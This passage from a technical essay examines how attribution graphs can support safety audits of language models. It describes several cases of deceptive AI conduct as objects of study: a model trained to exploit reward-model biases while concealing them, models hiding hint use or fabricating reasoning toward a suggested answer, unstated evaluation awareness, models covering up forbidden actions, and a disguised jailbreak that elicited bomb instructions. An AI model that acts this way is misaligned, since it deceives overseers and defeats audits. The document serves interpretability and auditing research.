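The filter goes wrong because its null model has no counterpart in the network. Neal illustrates the null model with air traffic, where each of New York's passengers chooses a destination at random. Nothing in a language model divides up a feature's input like this, so the p-value measures only how uneven the shares are. The p-value also depends on earlier pruning. If a researcher deletes C's 80 smallest inputs, which together supply 20 per cent of the total, the 5 per cent share becomes 6.25 per cent of what is left. With 20 inputs left, its p-value is 0.29, and the filter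 deletes an edge it would otherwise have kept.

The filter also treats a larger weight as a stronger tie, but large weights of opposite sign can cancel. Suppose a feature has inputs of +50, −49 and +2 and fires when their total exceeds 2. The total is 3, so the feature fires, but without the +2 input the total would be 1 and it would not. That input makes up only 2 per cent of the absolute total, and its p-value is 0.96.

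The filter also treats each edge separately, although many edges in an attribution graph have a common source. If one earlier feature activates 30 similar features that each supply 1 per cent of C's input, each of their edges to C has a p-value of 0.37 and the filter deletes them all. If the 30 features were merged into one node, its edge would supply 30 per cent and pass easily. The result therefore depends on how finely the dictionary divides features, a problem that airport networks don't have.

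Correcting for multiple tests would make matters worse. In a graph with a million edges, a Bonferroni correction lowers the cut-off to 0.00000005. An input to C would then need a share of about 16 per cent, and an input to D more than 99.9 per cent. The correction would limit how many edges pass under a random division of weight, not how many edges play no part in the model's computation. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) proposes controlling the false discovery rate for features, but a graph would need an equivalent for edges. Researchers sometimes call edges significant without testing them against any null. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) counts 1,393,850 "significant" edges from one layer of a model of cells, using cut-offs for the size and consistency of each effect.

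Even a suitable null for edge weights would not show whether the edges predict the effects of changing the model. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, zeroed single features in a small Pythia model and compared the changes in the next layer's features with those the graph predicted. The median error was 0.739, on a scale where predicting no change would score 1, even though the edges were exact derivatives.

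## Using a summary graph in a safety audit: the hidden-goal model and what must be measured

A safety audit looks for dangerous abilities or aims that a model's ordinary behaviour does not reveal. Anthropic tried attribution graphs for this purpose on a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden goal, so they could compare the graphs with a known answer.

### A model trained to please its graders

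Developers often train language models using a reward model, a second network that imitates human ratings of answers. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit the mistakes of reward models. They first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study, which listed supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also began to exploit other biases from the documents, such as a preference for poems followed by a verse about the poem itself. This suggests that it had a general aim of pleasing reward models, because separate habits would not have spread to biases it had not been trained to exploit.

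In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on this model and drew attribution graphs of its answers. One feature responded to the invented study and the biases it described. In ordinary documents it fired almost only on such text, but it also fired on all 100 short prompts formatted as a dialogue between a human and an assistant. Without this format, it fired on only one of the same prompts, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris. Five related features fired on 19 to 100 per cent of the dialogues and on at most 3 per cent of the unformatted prompts.

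They then suppressed these features while the model answered three prompts.

| Behaviour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a verse about the poem | about 48 per cent | about 12 per cent |
| Adding advice to call 911 to a list of law schools | 42 per cent | 6 per cent |
| Adding advice to vote to the same list | 56 per cent | 0 per cent |
| Naming the best ingredient for soup in one word | "Chocolate" | "vegetables" |

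The law school percentages come from samples of 50 answers, so a count of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 per cent.

In the graphs for the poem and the law schools, features for the dialogue format feed the bias features, which combine with features for poetry or law to activate features for adding a remark to a finished answer. In the soup graph, the bias features promote "Chocolate" only weakly. Most of the support comes from routes that bypass them, including direct edges from features for herbs, so an auditor who blamed the hidden goal alone would have missed the larger cause. The model had been trained on the chocolate bias, and Lindsey and colleagues think it learned a fixed habit of mentioning chocolate alongside its general aim.

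### What a blind auditor could have concluded

Lindsey and colleagues knew the model's hidden goal, where it came from and which odd behaviours to examine. Marks and colleagues had run a blind test, in which four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal. Three of the teams found it, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, attacks on the model's behaviour and searches of its training data. Their success is evidence that a blind audit can work, but it doesn't show that attribution graphs would have been enough.

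With the graphs, a blind auditor would at least have had a strong lead, since there is no obvious reason for a feature about the biases of reward models to fire in every dialogue. But the lead depended on the dictionary, whose training text included the invented documents and so probably helped it learn such a specific feature. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with an open Llama model, it used a dictionary from the original Llama, in which a feature related to reinforcement learning was active when the model exploited the biases. Simple methods that used only prompts and answers failed to uncover the goal, and Anthropic is unsure whether the feature would have led a blind team to the goal.

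The auditor could have concluded from the lead and the suppression experiments that features about reward-model biases contribute to several odd behaviours. This evidence would not have ruled out other hidden goals or shown that suppressing these features would prevent the exploitation of every bias.

### Features and text descriptions in later audits

Several later investigations used related tools, though not full circuit graphs. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, looked for the features behind harmful answers from OpenAI's models. OpenAI's earlier method started from the features whose activations differed most before and after a problematic round of training. Attribution instead estimates how much each feature contributes to the answer, which amounts to a graph one step deep. This is closer to what an auditor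 needs, because a feature can change a great deal without affecting an answer.

Other audits have looked for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its test results are misleading. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says Anthropic's study of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 influenced his team's plans.

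Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 used natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. The descriptions revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods. A description may identify what the model represented, but it has no edges, so finding out whether that representation changed the answer takes a separate experiment.

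### Comparing stated reasoning with circuits

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and auditors want to know whether the written steps match the computation. Lindsey and colleagues compared the two in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model worked out the square root of 0.64, the graph contained the calculation the model described. When the model had to find a cosine it could not calculate, and the user had suggested an answer of 4, the graph showed the model working backwards from that answer. Features for 4 and for a later multiplication by 5 led to an intermediate value of 0.8, which the model then presented as the result of a calculation.

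Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by suggesting other answers. In the cosine problem, the model's written reasoning consistently led to whatever answer the user had suggested, but in the square-root problem the model kept to the correct answer. The graph did not explain why the model used the hint at all, which probably depends on attention. They also had a clear guess about the result beforehand, which an auditor may not have.

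Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried to automate the comparison in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*. For each sentence of reasoning, their detector picks a few tokens that the model was uncertain about and that would change what follows if replaced. It builds a small attribution graph from those tokens, and a neural network condenses the graph into a vector. The detector compares these vectors, and the links between them, with vectors taken from the model's activations on the same sentences. If the difference is too large, it flags the reasoning as unfaithful.

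On four sets of questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, the detector was right about 69 to 78 per cent of the time. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 1.4 to 4.2 points above the best earlier method on each set. The detector learned from the labels of human annotators, who looked for visible signs of unfaithfulness, such as reasoning that seems to justify an answer chosen in advance. Its accuracy therefore measures agreement with people who could not see the computation either. The detector also did badly when it was trained on mathematics and tested on other kinds of question, or the reverse. Most F1 scores in those tests were less than half those of a detector trained on the kind of question being tested.

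In *Believe it or Not*, a 2026 conference paper, Singhal and Kumar avoided the labelling problem by training a small Gemma model to hide a known behaviour. The model learned to use hints in multiple-choice questions without ever mentioning them in its written reasoning. It scored 98 per cent with hints and 38 per cent without. Singhal and Kumar then applied transcoders trained on the original model, expecting them to fail wherever training had added new computation. The failures were concentrated in layers 20 to 23, and two features that were inactive in the original model were active in the trained model on every tested prompt.

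Only about a tenth of the total change in the signal was specific to hints, and the transcoders could not separate that part from harmless changes in format. Singhal and Kumar found a correlation of 0.971 between the errors with correct hints and those with wrong hints, which they consider proof that the model conceals hints regardless of content. A general change in format could produce much the same correlation, so it is weaker evidence than they claim.

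### Three claims an audit might make

An auditor might use a summary graph to support three kinds of claim, and a different error would make each one false.

| Claim | Error that defeats it | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| A feature contributed to the behaviour | Spurious edge | How often drawn edges fail when tested in the original model |
| It acted through a given step | Rerouted edge | Whether the effect disappears when only that step is blocked |
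| No path leads from the feature to the output | Hidden edge | An upper bound on the important edges left out |

Suppressing the bias features changed the original model's answers, which supports the claim that these features contribute to them. The experiment would be stronger with a control that suppresses random features to the same degree, since a large enough disturbance can change almost any answer.

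The same experiment does not establish whether the bias features act through features for adding a remark, as the graphs indicate. To test this, an auditor could suppress the bias features while holding the remark features at their original values. If the extra verse returns, the effect runs through the remark features; otherwise, the bias features also act by another route.

Both kinds of route can exist at once. For the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Lindsey and colleagues found a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" and direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with California ones made Haiku answer "Sacramento". This result is good evidence for the intermediate step, but it does not measure how much the direct edges contributed to the original answer.

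Claims that a path is absent are the hardest to support. One successful experiment can confirm a path, but ruling out every path requires accounting for all the edges, including those the method cannot represent. In experiments that Anthropic published in November 2025, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly. When a statement of harmful intent came before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent. Features that detect harm interacted with a refusal feature to draw attention away from the correct answer. Reversing the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93 per cent.

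This route runs through attention patterns, so a graph with frozen attention would omit it. An auditor relying on such a graph could report that no path leads from the refusal feature to the wrong answers, even though the feature caused most of them.

Even when a graph correctly shows that a path is missing from the computation, the explanation may lie outside the graph. Lindsey and colleagues studied a disguised request that led Haiku to spell out "BOMB" and begin giving instructions. Their graphs had no strong path towards refusal, but could not show why. After comparing these graphs with those of an ordinary refusal, they guessed that the model had not yet combined the word with the request to make a bomb. Activating a feature for that combination made the model refuse immediately, but only when attention was free to change.

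### Testing the edges that a graph shows

To estimate how many of the graph's edges are spurious, an auditor could pick some at random and test each one in the original model. If 8 out of 100 fail, the true failure rate is probably between 4 and 15 per cent. Unlike the published test of Anthropic's graphs, this test should let attention vary and exclude edges that are almost certain to pass.

The error rate for single edges understates the error rate for paths. If 92 per cent of edges are correct and errors are independent, all four edges of a four-step path will be correct only 72 per cent of the time. An auditor making a claim about a path therefore has to test the whole path.

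The next measurement is how well the graph predicts the model's behaviour on new prompts. Changing the suggested answer to the cosine problem was a small test of this kind. For the hidden-goal model, an auditor could write down which other biases the model should stop exploiting when the bias features are suppressed, and then test those predictions. Fixing the predictions first is important. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups of features before measuring the effects of interventions, so they couldn't adjust these to fit the results. But they selected the case studies because the graphs had shown something interesting, so the success rate in those cases can't be used to estimate the success rate on ordinary prompts.

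An audit should measure stability separately, because the circuit found for a behaviour can change with the prompts, the ablation and the discovery method. An auditor could rebuild the graph with different transcoders, random seeds and pruning rules, and report how often the path supporting the conclusion appears. If it appears in only one version, it is a poor basis for that conclusion.

### Bounding what a graph leaves out

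Suppose that an attribution graph omits 2 million edges. An auditor tests 300 of them, chosen at random, and finds that none matters. If a fraction q of the omitted edges were important, the chance of this result would be (1 − q)³⁰⁰. Setting that to 0.05 gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that at most about 1 per cent of the omitted edges matter. But with 2 million omitted edges, up to about 20,000 could still matter, which is more than enough to implement a hidden goal.

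The limit falls slowly as the auditor runs more tests. Lowering it to 100 important edges would take about 60,000 clean tests. If only 10 edges carried the goal, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 0.15 per cent of the time. If only one edge were important, the auditor would have to test 1.9 million of the 2 million to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Random sampling can therefore show that a graph is mostly complete, but it can't rule out a small mechanism. Testing the edges with the largest estimated effects first is more efficient, provided the estimates don't miss the same edges as the graph.

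Gradient estimates miss some connections because they fail where a curve is flat. Kramár and colleagues found that this often affects the parts of an attention head that determine where it attends. Suppose a token's attention score is 10 points above that of its only rival, so it gets nearly all the attention. On the corrupted prompt, its score falls to 2 points below the rival's, and its share of attention drops to 12 per cent. The gradient at the starting point predicts a drop of only about 0.05 percentage points. Their improved method, AtP*, recalculates the attention directly and uses gradients only for the later steps.

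They note that wrongly included nodes are easy to remove, because testing the top candidates exposes them. Finding wrongly excluded ones would mean testing every node, which the estimates are supposed to avoid. They therefore bound the size of what AtP* may have missed by testing nodes in groups. After setting aside the nodes with the highest estimates, they draw random subsets of the rest, including each node with probability p. They replace all the values in a subset at once with values from another prompt, and measure the change in the output. For each node n they calculate

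estimate(n) = average change when n is in the subset − average change when it is not

If subsets with the node change the loss by 0.30 on average and subsets without it by 0.22, the node's estimated effect is 0.08. Each run provides information about every node, so the method doesn't need a separate run for each.

To get a bound, Kramár and colleagues test the hypothesis that the node's true effect is at least θ, using

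t = (θ − |estimate(n)|) / standard error

With a standard error of 0.02, the data rule out effects above about 0.113 at 95 per cent confidence. Four times as many runs would halve the standard error and lower the limit to about 0.096. The limit that covers every excluded node is the highest of their individual limits. This needs no Bonferroni correction, because every individual test must support the claim that all the nodes are below θ.

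They tried the method on Pythia-12B, leaving out the 1,024 nodes that AtP* ranked highest. On a single pair of prompts, AtP* had missed a node with a large effect, and the bound fell to the size of that effect reasonably early. On a larger set of prompts, where AtP* had missed no node with a large effect, the bound kept falling as they added runs.

This kind of bound is more useful to an auditor than the count from 300 edges, because it limits how large a missed effect can be. An auditor would have to adapt it to edges and features, since Kramár and colleagues applied it to neurons and parts of attention heads. The bound also holds only for the prompts and replacement values tested, so an edge that is inactive on all of them may still matter on the prompt that triggers the hidden behaviour.

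Tests of single nodes miss redundant nodes. Tests that replace a random subset, including each node with probability p, detect them but give each one a smaller estimated effect. Suppose the output changes by 1 only when two nodes are both replaced. With p = 0.1, only a tenth of the subsets that contain the first node also contain the second, so the estimated effect of each is 0.1. If three nodes must all be replaced, it is 0.01.

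The method assumes that the effects of individual edges roughly add up, but in these cases they don't. Testing every pair is impractical, because 2 million edges form 2 trillion pairs. An adversarial search for the most damaging combination, like the one used in parameter decomposition, would be a stricter check.

None of these bounds covers what the graph cannot represent. An audit should therefore report the unexplained share of influence, which is the share that passes through error nodes, for the exact prompt being audited. That figure still excludes connections through attention patterns and inactive features, which have no standard score.

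The transcoder for the hidden-goal model was trained without dialogues, but the suspicious behaviour occurs in dialogues, so its average error on ordinary text would be a poor substitute for its error on dialogues. The absence of a feature from the graph is also hard to interpret when the transcoder's dictionary is incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned rhyme in about half of the poems they studied. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

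### A source of hypotheses or a source of evidence

Lindsey and colleagues take the more cautious view that a graph suggests what to test, and experiments on the original model provide the evidence. They report that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A low success rate matters little for generating hypotheses, since a useful lead can save weeks of work and a false one fails when tested. The hidden-goal case fits this view well, because the suppression experiments would be just as convincing if the lead had come from somewhere else.

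Using a graph directly as evidence is more demanding, especially when the graph contains nothing suspicious. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden goal, and the method would reveal such a goal 25 per cent of the time. If the method never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers that chance only to 7.7 per cent (0.075/0.975). If the method revealed such a goal 90 per cent of the time, a clean result would lower it to 1.1 per cent. Lindsey and colleagues similarly expect that finding no problems would be only modest evidence of safety, because the method has a significant chance of missing them.

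The argument for treating graphs as evidence is that nobody can run careful experiments on every answer a model gives, so an automated detector like Shen and colleagues' has to work from the graph alone. Such a detector could be useful even if the graph didn't explain every mechanism correctly, as long as its alarms were reliable. Checking their reliability requires cases where the true computation is known, as in Singhal and Kumar's experiment.

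Developers have put more weight on practical results. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team reports moving away from ambitious reverse engineering towards problems whose solution it can measure. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says attribution graphs have taught its researchers a great deal, but that the outputs are still complex objects that need interpretation.

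*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. The team used to aim mainly to explain fully how networks work, by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. It now prioritises work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitoring them may require access to their activations. Another is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, although Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

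A circuit graph is more useful for investigating an incident than for a general audit. After an incident, the investigator knows the behaviour and the prompt, and usually wants to establish that something contributed, which an experiment can confirm. Certifying a model before release requires claiming that something is absent across prompts nobody has written yet.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026, is more optimistic about understanding whole networks. Cammarata argues that most neurons are understandable, even in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that researchers can study them directly, using large-scale experiments to test their explanations. If so, auditors would no longer need a replacement model and would avoid the errors that transcoders introduce. They would still have to decide which of the network's connections to leave out, and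 to bound the effect of those omissions.
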